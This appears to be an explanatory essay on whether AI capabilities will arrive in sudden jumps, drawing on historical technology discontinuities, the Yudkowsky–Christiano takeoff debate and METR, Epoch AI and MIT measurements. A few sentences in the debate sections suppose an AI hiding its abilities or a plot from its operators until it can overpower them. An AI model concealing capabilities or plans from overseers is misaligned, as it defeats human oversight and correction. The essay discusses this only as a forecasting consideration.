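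Even a jump that comes entirely from the scoring can matter in practice, because some tasks are useful only when completed without error. A bank transfer with one wrong digit fails, for example. The work of Schaeffer and colleagues makes such jumps easier to predict, because someone who tracks per-step reliability can estimate when a task of known length will become feasible. Tasks also differ in length and in how much error they tolerate, so they need not all become feasible at the same time.

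### What past technologies did

If jumps are common in technology generally, we should be more inclined to expect one in AI. AI Impacts spent several years looking for past jumps. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the researchers gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching the web for images of abrupt graphs. They then looked for measures with usable historical data, and deliberately favoured those that seemed likely to contain a jump.

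*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress, and fifteen had one equal to at least a hundred. Many of these jumps departed from very unclear trends. The paper counted only ten events that had clearly produced more than a century of progress at once, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the George Washington Bridge and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

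Nuclear weapons are the most famous of the ten. Over about a thousand years, chemists had raised the power of explosives from roughly half to twice that of TNT, weight for weight. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts this jump at around seven thousand years of progress.

Early atomic bombs suddenly allowed a single aircraft to destroy a city, but they did not clearly improve explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,000 a ton in 1920. Producing one more early atomic bomb cost about $17,000 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 if development costs are included. These estimates are rough, and the TNT figure leaves out the cost of the rest of the bomb.

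The nuclear bomb is also a less direct precedent for AI than people sometimes assume. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that Yudkowsky's comparison of AI to a uranium pile is about the start of the chain reaction. The leap in the power of weapons was a separate event that came mainly from the enormous gap between chemical and nuclear energy.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how two gradual trends can produce a jump. Passenger liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts estimates that this was a discontinuity of 351 years. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could already fly at around 30 miles an hour, which liners didn't match until about 1909, but it couldn't fly far enough to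 cross the ocean. Aircraft speed and range both kept improving, but the extra speed didn't affect the Atlantic record until range reached about 1,600 miles, so sixteen years of improvement showed up in the record at once.

Someone tracking the range of aircraft could have predicted this. Grace makes the same point about intercontinental missiles, which cut the time needed to send a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. A missile that coasts for most of its flight must travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so anyone following the progress of rockets could have predicted a leap in speed once rockets could fly that far.

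Several famous inventions produced no clear jump. Penicillin didn't cause one in the trend for syphilis deaths, which were already falling. After the printing press, the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43, and this lasting change in growth rate mattered more than any single jump. Jumps and changes of rate often go together. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. A jump may be the start of a steeper climb, though Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

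### How much can the base rate tell us?

Grace puts the chance of a large, robust discontinuity in a trend at about 0.1% in a given year, which comes to roughly 2% over twenty years. But such discontinuities accounted for about 14% of all the progress in the trends. The annual rate is relevant to whether AI will jump next year, while the share of progress is a better guide to whether AI will pass a particular level, such as human ability, in a jump.

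Both figures are more like upper bounds than ordinary averages, because the researchers searched for jumps. They may also have missed some jumps, since they studied certain trends only over short periods. Grace thinks many details may be wrong but would be surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three events.

How large a jump looks can depend as much on the curve chosen for the earlier trend as on the data. The *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which represents about 400 years of progress if ship sizes were growing exponentially. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. On that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. It was also a commercial failure, and on many measures nobody built a larger ship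 for forty years.

How often jumps appear also depends on what people measure. The 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests this is because people work hard on whatever they care about most and so find many small improvements. If so, we should expect more jumps in individual AI skills than in the overall value of AI to its users.

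Somebody who looks at enough measures will probably find a jump. If fifty unrelated measures each had a 0.1% chance per year of a large discontinuity, the chance of at least one within twenty years would be 63%. AI benchmarks are related, so the real figure would differ, but a single graph showing a jump is still weak evidence unless the person presenting it chose the measure beforehand.

Finally, the survey leaves out cases in which a measure starts from zero. The first scooter of a new brand, for example, is infinitely many years of progress in the number of such scooters, but this is uninteresting. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argues that the base rate can still apply to AGI even if it is a first of this kind, because an important first should also show up in some broader measure that people were already improving, such as the ability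 to turn resources into profit. For example, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was 2,085 years ahead of the trend set by ships, which had carried messages across the ocean for centuries.

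## Why might AI jump, and why might it not?

Large jumps are rare in technology, so anyone who expects one in AI needs a reason to think AI is unusual. Katja Grace had started a list of the reasons people give before she surveyed past jumps. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) wrote that she didn't find any of them very compelling. But she suspected she was missing something, because many people who had thought about the question gave a substantial probability to a takeoff led by a single project.

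Paul Christiano published his own version of the list at the same time and came to a similar view. In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked it line by line, and the two then argued directly. Many of the best replies on both sides come from that exchange.

### The step from chimpanzees to humans

Yudkowsky compared people with chimpanzees in 2008, and Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, puts rough numbers on the comparison. Chimpanzees have about four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans about four times as many as chimpanzees. The difference between monkeys and chimpanzees looks fairly unimportant, while the step to humans led to language, mathematics and nuclear weapons. That step took about seven million of the 500 million years since animal evolution took off. If AI research, which dates from the 1950s, followed the same proportions, it would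 go from a chimpanzee's level to a human's in about a year. Alexander admits that the comparison is very forced.

Christiano concedes that the analogy is awkward for him, but answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes might have made them much better at both. Alexander compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales leap from almost nothing to millions, but only because the managers had neglected something obvious. AI developers want their systems to be useful, so they are unlikely to neglect an obvious improvement for long. AI Impacts adds that people may owe much of their success to sharing discoveries through language rather than to being far cleverer than apes as individuals.

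Yudkowsky replied that brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals can also design nuclear plants. He concluded that a small change to some possible mind designs must bring a huge range of new abilities.

This shows that such a change is possible, but developers who reward every small gain in usefulness may reach the same abilities more gradually. The researcher Carl Shulman, who joined the 2021 discussions, thought this was already happening, because AI had been surpassing humans in one field after another for decades while using far less computing power than a brain.

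### One missing insight

If general intelligence depends on one simple idea, somebody might discover it all at once. AI Impacts gives some reasons to suspect that it is simple. For example, evolution found it fairly quickly, and the mental moves needed to play Go might be most of what a large class of intellectual work requires. But people have invented many simple things, and very few caused a large jump.

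The size of the last breakthrough before AGI depends on how many are still needed. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map disagreements about AI risk, counts three major approaches in the history of AI (hand-coded knowledge, search and deep learning) and perhaps thirty smaller breakthroughs. If AGI needs only one or two more, the last could take AI from far below human level to AGI. If it needs another hundred, the last would hardly stand out from the others.

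In 2021 Yudkowsky expected at least one more big insight, and perhaps two to four. He didn't think companies would reach AGI just by making the same networks larger. He counted learning how to train deep networks at all as a big insight, while Christiano saw it as an accumulation of small tricks, mostly from different groups. Since they couldn't agree on how to count past insights, it's hard to trust anyone's count of those still to come. There may also be none left, in which case AGI needs only more computing power and engineering, and this argument gives no reason to expect a jump.

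### A machine with a part missing

A nearly complete system can also be nearly useless. The clearest example is whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain into software. Someone who had done 99% of the work would presumably have far less than 99% of a working mind. Yudkowsky's example was the Wright brothers' aircraft. The prototypes they built before it didn't fly, so they weren't just slower aeroplanes.

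Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, answered on Christiano's behalf that the first flight made little difference to the travel industry, and that aircraft changed travel only after decades of investment. In Christiano's view, AI had already had its first flight and was now in the long period of investment that follows.

The argument from missing parts is strong for brain emulation but much weaker for language models, which companies were selling long before the models could do most intellectual work.

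### Spare computing power

If somebody finds the missing piece, AI built with it could spread very quickly. Finding a good design for an AI probably takes more computing power than training it, and training takes more than running one copy. A company with enough computers to find the design could therefore run a vast number of copies.

AI Impacts replies that most software can be copied quickly. Millions of people can install a better audio player at once, but it replaces one that was only slightly worse. Copying can't easily create a jump, though it can make one bigger.

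Scaling up a single system is a similar case. If extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers would normally have bought it already. The exception is a new method that suddenly lets them use far more hardware, provided they aren't already spending close to their limit. Christiano pointed out that a hundredfold increase in spending is easy when it means $1 million and harder when it means $100 million, and he expected it only for the most important tasks when it means $10 billion. This kind of jump should therefore become less likely as budgets grow, although a method that used existing computers far more efficiently would make it more likely again.

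### Progress that outsiders can't see

Yudkowsky also argued that AI could improve a great deal while the public noticed little. He said people could already design a vaccine in a day but then spent far longer getting permission to sell it. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky has seriously said that AI might end the world before ordinary people can buy self-driving cars. An AI that meant to overpower people would also have a reason to hide its abilities until it was strong enough to succeed.

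Christiano thought that AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots and semiconductors, and that some governments would probably allow it. But he conceded that a hard takeoff would be very likely if people were at first unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its capabilities, and then one day became willing.

The public would most plausibly be surprised by progress that companies had kept hidden, because this doesn't require a break in any trend. In September 2026, for example, outsiders learned that OpenAI had a stronger model than GPT-6 Astra only when the company announced what that model had done. But people inside a company might have watched the same system improve steadily for months, so public surprise is poor evidence that capability jumped.

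### Does a slightly worse version come first?

Christiano's main argument for gradual change is that it's usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. If the worse version is almost as useful, somebody will build it first. So before any AI transforms the economy completely, a somewhat weaker one should already have changed it a great deal.

Yudkowsky accepts that there is nearly always a precursor, but he doesn't think it needs to have had much impact. For example, nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions. He also didn't know of an earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth 10% as much as Amazon.

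These are good counterexamples, but people prefer a currency or marketplace that many others use, which helps the leader pull away. An AI that helps with programming is useful to its first customer even if nobody else has it. Alexander notes that in some laboratories interns do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for certain problems, and an AI could likewise be valuable while doing only part of the work. Christiano's argument is therefore convincing for AI as a tool, but weaker where success is all or nothing. For example, an AI that could hide only 95% of a plot from its operators would have good reason not to start, but it might go ahead once it could hide all of it.

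### Do competitors leave large gains unclaimed?

Even where there is a sharp threshold, competition can remove much of the jump in value for money. AI Impacts imagines that guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The first such gun would be far better but far more expensive, so bullet speed would jump while value for money might not. Something similar seems to have happened with early atomic bombs.

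Christiano thought that DeepMind leapt ahead at Go because it put a large team onto a problem that mostly individual programmers had worked on. Such a leap would be much harder in an industry where many companies were spending billions on the same goal. He said that within a few years he would be very surprised if a clever innovation helped more than spending four times as much on computing.

Figures in the original paper on the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, suggested that it could match earlier translation systems with between a tenth and a hundredth of the computing power. Christiano admitted that this surprised him and counted it as evidence against his view, but he expected such gains to shrink as the field grew.

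Yudkowsky thought Christiano was describing a better-run civilisation than ours. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's idea of "secrets", important and discoverable facts that few people know or are looking for. He said that if investors pursued every promising idea, factories would have been ready to make mRNA vaccines on the first day of the Covid pandemic.

Christiano's argument gets stronger as more money goes into AI, and analysts now expect companies to spend trillions on data centres. But if every company spends its money on the same method, a small group working on a neglected alternative could still surprise them.

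### Many skills, few precedents

There may not be a single human level for AI to cross. AI Impacts points out that people vary in skill and that the gap between people and machines differs by task. So we should expect machines to overtake people at different times in different kinds of work.

But uneven skills can also produce a jump. A car that replaces its driver must be good enough at every part of driving, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. Bicycle safety might therefore improve suddenly when such cars become common. People can often use a machine's strengths before it is ready to replace them, as drivers do with satellite navigation, but they can't use a computer's reaction speed while still steering themselves. So many of the gains should arrive early and separately, but some won't come until the machine's weakest skill is good enough.

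The rarity of past jumps is the most general argument against one in AI, and the easiest to override with specific evidence. Yudkowsky and his colleague Rob Bensinger didn't see how records of ships and bridges could reveal whether there is an undiscovered algorithm for general intelligence. Shulman replied that these records are evidence about how good ideas are distributed. When thousands of people contribute, progress mostly comes in small pieces, including in computer science. He thought AI progress would accelerate enormously once AI fed back into its own development, but that a huge algorithmic leap at exactly the same time would be a "separate, additional miracle".

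This seems a fair place to start, but someone who knows a technology in detail should rely on that knowledge instead. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that the atomic bomb rested on entirely new physics, which gave people good reason to expect a jump even before a bomb was tested. He didn't know of a comparable reason to expect a jump in AI.

### Why Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to bet

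When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated on Discord in September 2021, Yudkowsky said he mainly expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until AI killed everybody within seconds. He thought the system responsible might be an odd prototype that had never earned much money. Christiano expected AI to become steadily more valuable in many industries, with investment rising into the trillions. He argued that if some system could improve itself beyond human control in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month and would have got there first.

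Christiano was tired of hearing that reality kept surprising people like him, and offered to bet on almost anything. But he and Yudkowsky struggled to find a question on which their predictions differed. Each thought his own view fitted the present well, and both would forecast an ordinary benchmark by extending the trend. Yudkowsky wouldn't predict sudden leaps in AI revenue either, because he thought regulation would hold revenue back. Alexander writes that their two worlds "look the same until you are dead", so Yudkowsky would also have trouble collecting on a bet he won.

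Yudkowsky and Christiano did find some events that would favour one view over the other. Yudkowsky said it would be a great victory for Christiano if somebody spent $10 trillion training one model, or if fairly good programmers commonly earned $20 million a year. Christiano said it would count significantly against his own view if DeepMind beat its sister laboratory, Google Brain, at translation the following year with a tenth of the computing power.

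Yudkowsky also suggested the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as a test of their views. He thought a machine proof before AI had greatly accelerated the economy would fit his view better than Christiano's. Christiano put the chance of an automated proof before the world economy sustained growth of 7% a year at one in three. Yudkowsky put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at about 40% if the end came within five years or so, and 65% if it took longer.

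In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's model Claude (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The world economy was still growing far more slowly than 7%. This order of events fits Yudkowsky's picture better, but it is only modest evidence against Christiano, who had given it a reasonable chance and said it wouldn't surprise him much.

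### The Olympiad forecast

Christiano and Yudkowsky formally recorded their disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of six hard problems for school students. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano had started below 4%, but raised his estimate after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. Solving four problems is enough for gold in some years, and he thought machines would find several kinds of problem fairly easy.

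Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility instead of money. Yudkowsky put the probability of an AI winning gold at 16% and Christiano put it at 8%. If an AI won, Yudkowsky would gain one "bit" of credit, because he had given that outcome twice the probability. If none did, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% to Yudkowsky's 84%.

OpenAI and Google both reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The terms were somewhat unclear, because Yudkowsky had at first talked about the capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before that year's contest. The prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

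Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. But he had also explained that the forecast tested little of the wider dispute, because there was almost no earlier trend to extrapolate, few people had invested in automated theorem proving, and it had little economic importance. His theory's firmest predictions were about crowded, lucrative fields. He was also uneasy that many deep-learning researchers would probably have given an even higher probability than Yudkowsky's 16%. The result therefore shows that he underestimated AI at mathematics, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI in general will jump.

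### What the two camps shared

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* compares the two men's public views with those of Robin Hanson and a generic sceptic:

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Jump around human level, apart from self-improvement | Yes | No | No | No |
| Economic growth afterwards | Ever faster, with no significant slower doublings first | Ever faster, after complete doublings that take around a year | Doubling every few weeks or months | Doubling over years or longer |
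| Capability spread among many systems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Christiano is called a gradualist mainly because he was arguing with Yudkowsky, who thought an AI that was mediocre at improving itself might come only a month, or even an hour, before one that was great at it. Christiano still expected AI's impact to double in about a year once it contributed as much to its own development as people did. Later doublings might take six months and then three.

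Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed much more about what the world would look like beforehand. Christiano thought AI would already have transformed the economy, so governments and companies would know that something enormous was happening. Yudkowsky thought life might still look fairly normal. Raemon, a commenter whom Alexander quotes, found Christiano's version potentially more frightening, because weaker systems could change the world so much that any plan for dealing with the most powerful ones would be out of date before anyone could use it.

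## Has AI progress so far come in jumps?

When Yudkowsky and Christiano argued in 2021, they had little long-running data on what AI could do. Researchers have since built several measures that track AI's abilities over years. On most of them, AI has improved very fast, and even faster since 2024, but its progress looks more like a steepening curve than a series of jumps. Most of this evidence comes from programming and mathematics, with far less from other kinds of work.

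### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. A two-hour horizon therefore measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. When AI agents succeed at a task, they are typically several times faster than people.

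METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR assembles self-contained tasks that a program can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. It pays professionals in those fields, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
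3. It gives the model suitable tools and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. It fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones.
5. It finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log(*T*), where *p* is the chance of success and *T* is the length of the task. The left-hand side, called the log-odds, is zero when *p* is 50%, so the horizon is the length at which *b* log(*T*) equals *a*. The number *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

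A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks that are all about as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The people METR pays are also new to each project. Someone who already knows the code might finish much sooner, so METR warns that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could do a professional's normal day of work. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and that it did much worse when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test.

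### From one hour to 27

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried them.

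The horizon used to grow more slowly. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) gave a doubling time of about 210 days over the longer record, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. At the 210-day rate, a one-hour horizon in March 2025 would have grown to about seven hours by November 2026. The measured horizon is nearly four times that, about 13 months ahead of the old trend. AI Impacts requires a lead of ten years for even a moderate discontinuity, and this 13-month lead built up over many releases.

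Greenblatt had thought that 2025 might bring more abrupt progress. Companies were greatly increasing their use of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training rewards the successful ones. They were also completing training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. He had thought the horizon could plausibly reach eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was little more than two hours, and he saw no very large jumps that year.

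Single releases can still look like leaps. Claude Opus 4.5, when it was the leading model, had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. That increase is one and a quarter doublings, which would take about five months at one doubling every four months, so Opus 4.6 was perhaps two or three months ahead of that trend.

Even that is uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours, which ranges from almost no improvement to a thirteenfold one. Cotra, who now works at METR, didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally but concluded that her January forecasts, which included a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026, had been much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to that median, but the comparison is rough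 because METR had changed the tasks by then.

The intervals were so wide because METR was running out of difficult tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By May, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Small choices in the analysis had also begun to affect the results. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model that spring, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less.

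*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the new tasks are longer, but that METR mostly estimated how long they take people, so the 27-hour figure is rough.

The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's calculations with different treatments of the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It remains untested whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

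A tenfold rise in the horizon also doesn't always represent the same improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 models and found that AI has almost as much trouble with two-minute tasks as with half-hour ones. A fairly small improvement could therefore raise a model's horizon from three minutes to 30, and METR's graph would show a tenfold leap. Getting from 30 minutes to five hours is much harder, because outside that range difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length. The best models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so this effect can't explain the growth since then.

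### Work that a program can't mark

METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

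METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models of a year earlier. But the tasks are too few and the grades too coarse to establish a trend yet. If a future model clearly passes the bar, these grades won't show whether the improvement was gradual or sudden.

Companies' records of their own work give another view. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimated how often its coding agents finish real research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these results:

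| Estimated human effort | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The improvement was very rapid and about equally large in both bands. But an agent that still fails at more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks is far from a 27-hour horizon. Success rates also varied greatly with the kind of work. OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

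The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks this gap discredits the famous graphs. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as real-work horizons at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. He also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies.

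Naam's comparison has weaknesses. He obtained the benchmark horizons by converting scores from a different index, because METR hadn't measured the models directly. An 80% success rate is also a harsh standard for real work, and no model could reach it if more than a fifth of the tasks were impossible as set. But METR itself expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so Naam is right that the 27-hour figure doesn't apply to jobs in general.

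### Did the trend bend or break?

A trend *bends* when its slope changes, and *breaks* when the measure suddenly jumps to a new level. Suppose a score has been rising by 10 points a year. If the trend bends to 25 points a year, the score will be only about one point above the old line after a month, but 30 points above it after two years. If the trend instead breaks upwards by 10 points, the score will be a year ahead of the old line on the day the new model comes out, and will stay a year ahead if the old slope then resumes.

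The research group Epoch AI looked for such changes in four measures:

- **The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)**, a single score that combines results from many benchmarks.
- **METR's 50% time horizon**, on a logarithmic scale.
- **A mathematics index** that Epoch built from several sets of problems, from school competitions to research-level questions.
- **An index based on WeirdML V2**, a benchmark in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools.

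A flexible enough curve will fit almost any past data, so a good fit proves little. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore judged curves by how well they predicted results they hadn't been fitted to. The researchers tested eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a definite date. They fitted each curve to the early part of the record, measured its error over the following six months, then added the next observation and repeated the process. They also prepared the data in four different ways, partly to check that more frequent model releases weren't making progress look faster.

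Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The best description across the three was two separate straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for *reasoning models*, which produce a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The line for reasoning models began higher and rose two to three times as fast.

The 2024 jump in the time horizon was far smaller than the ten years of progress that AI Impacts' survey used as a standard. At one doubling every seven months, ten years of progress would multiply the time horizon by more than 100,000. The change in the growth rate has mattered more than the jump, because its effect has kept growing.

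It's also hard to say exactly what changed. Around the time reasoning models appeared, companies were doing more reinforcement learning and letting models use more computing power for each answer. Epoch AI acknowledges its split between reasoning and non-reasoning models isn't clean. Some of the break may come from changes that were gradual inside the companies but reached the public in a few releases.

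Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines, so the data can't show whether AI progress moved to a faster but constant pace or is still speeding up. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend heavily on which is true.

A single straight line fitted the WeirdML results best, showing no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because companies hadn't trained their models for such restrictive conditions. But WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change could easily have gone undetected. The three measures that did accelerate are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to use. Progress in subjects without such checks may not have sped up as much.

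Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026, may have been a new break from the trend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that this depended on the index used. Outside estimates put Mythos on trend on Epoch AI's index, but on Anthropic's own version, which probably gives more weight to coding and agentic work, it represented about six months of progress in two months.

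METR's tasks were too short to show whether Mythos was a jump. Todd estimated from its other scores that its horizon would be around 40 hours, but METR's longest task took 30. He thought the most likely explanations were chance, Anthropic catching up after falling behind, or an unusually large training run that the company couldn't keep repeating. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November METR estimated Anthropic's progress at about twice its historical rate. People disagree about how much of that increase is due to AI itself. But even if Mythos did represent six months of progress made in two, it arrived only four months early.

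### Crashing waves and rising tides

Most workers aren't programmers. The largest study so far to cover other kinds of work is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the FutureTech group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It describes two ways automation could advance. In a *crashing wave*, AI goes quickly from failing at a narrow set of tasks to succeeding at them, then moves on to the next set. In a *rising tide*, AI steadily improves at nearly everything at once.

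Mertens and colleagues started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to pick out the tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time, and studied 6,648 of them. For each task, they wrote one or two concrete examples that included the necessary information, making 12,078 in all. Five models from a pool of 41 then attempted each example.

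People with experience of the work gave the answers more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9. A score of 7 meant the answer was just good enough for a manager to accept without edits, 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and 9 meant it was better. The raters also estimated how long each task would take a person, and the researchers dropped examples that the raters considered unrealistic.

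Across all models and tasks, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. Success varied less between occupations than one might expect, from 49.8% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair. The 69% figure covers only tasks with a substantial written part.

Task length made surprisingly little difference. Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of logistic curve as METR and found that a tenfold increase in length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, which would reduce a 60% success rate to about 53%. The researchers detected no effect of length in about half of the 22 occupational groups, although some of those groups had few ratings.

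METR's original data give a much steeper slope. Mertens and colleagues re-estimated it as −1.08, four times their own. The difference is easiest to see by taking a task that AI completes 60% of the time and then making it shorter or longer:

| Length of the task | Success with MIT's slope | Success with METR's slope |
|---|---|---|
| A hundredth as long | 72% | 93% |
| A tenth as long | 66% | 82% |
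| The same | 60% | 60% |
| Ten times as long | 53% | 34% |
| A hundred times as long | 47% | 15% |

METR's slope implies that AI almost always succeeds or almost always fails at most tasks, with mixed results only in a fairly narrow range of task lengths. AI would be moderately good at everything if MIT's slope is right.

Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks, which is consistent with a rising tide. Larger models, by contrast, beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks and had only a modest advantage on long ones.

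Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take people an hour and a half rose from 60% to 70%. Mertens and colleagues project that, if that pace continues, by 2030 AI will complete most of the tasks in their study to a minimally acceptable standard 88 to 97% of the time. They project 85 to 96% for work as good as an average person's.

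They call this an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. That seems too confident, since their projection assumes a constant pace and Epoch AI found that the pace had increased in three of the four measures it examined.

The MIT data also yield a doubling time of 2.7 months for the length of task that AI can do at a given success rate, which is shorter than METR's. This doesn't mean that AI is improving faster at office work than at programming. The MIT curve is so flat that doubling the length of a task lowers the success rate by only about two percentage points. A two-point gain is therefore enough to double the feasible length, while on METR's curve it takes a gain of about eight points. Mertens and colleagues sensibly prefer to track the success rate itself, which rose by 8 to 10 points a year.

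### Why is one curve steep and the other flat?

Mertens and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for why MIT's curve is flatter than METR's. METR's collection includes tasks that take seconds, which almost every model can do, but dropping the shortest ones only changed METR's slope from −1.08 to −0.99. Errors in the raters' time estimates would flatten MIT's curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole difference. Combining 41 models didn't cause the flatness either, because most models had flat curves individually.

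They think the kind of task matters more. A METR task usually has one correct outcome, such as a working program, and a single uncorrected mistake can make the result wrong. Longer tasks leave more chances for such a mistake, as in the calculation with 100 steps. But a memo or lesson plan can contain several weak sentences and still be acceptable.

The scoring also differs. METR's tests run the finished program, while MIT's raters read an answer and judged whether a manager would accept it. Raters who only read an answer can easily miss mistakes that would show up only when somebody relied on the work.

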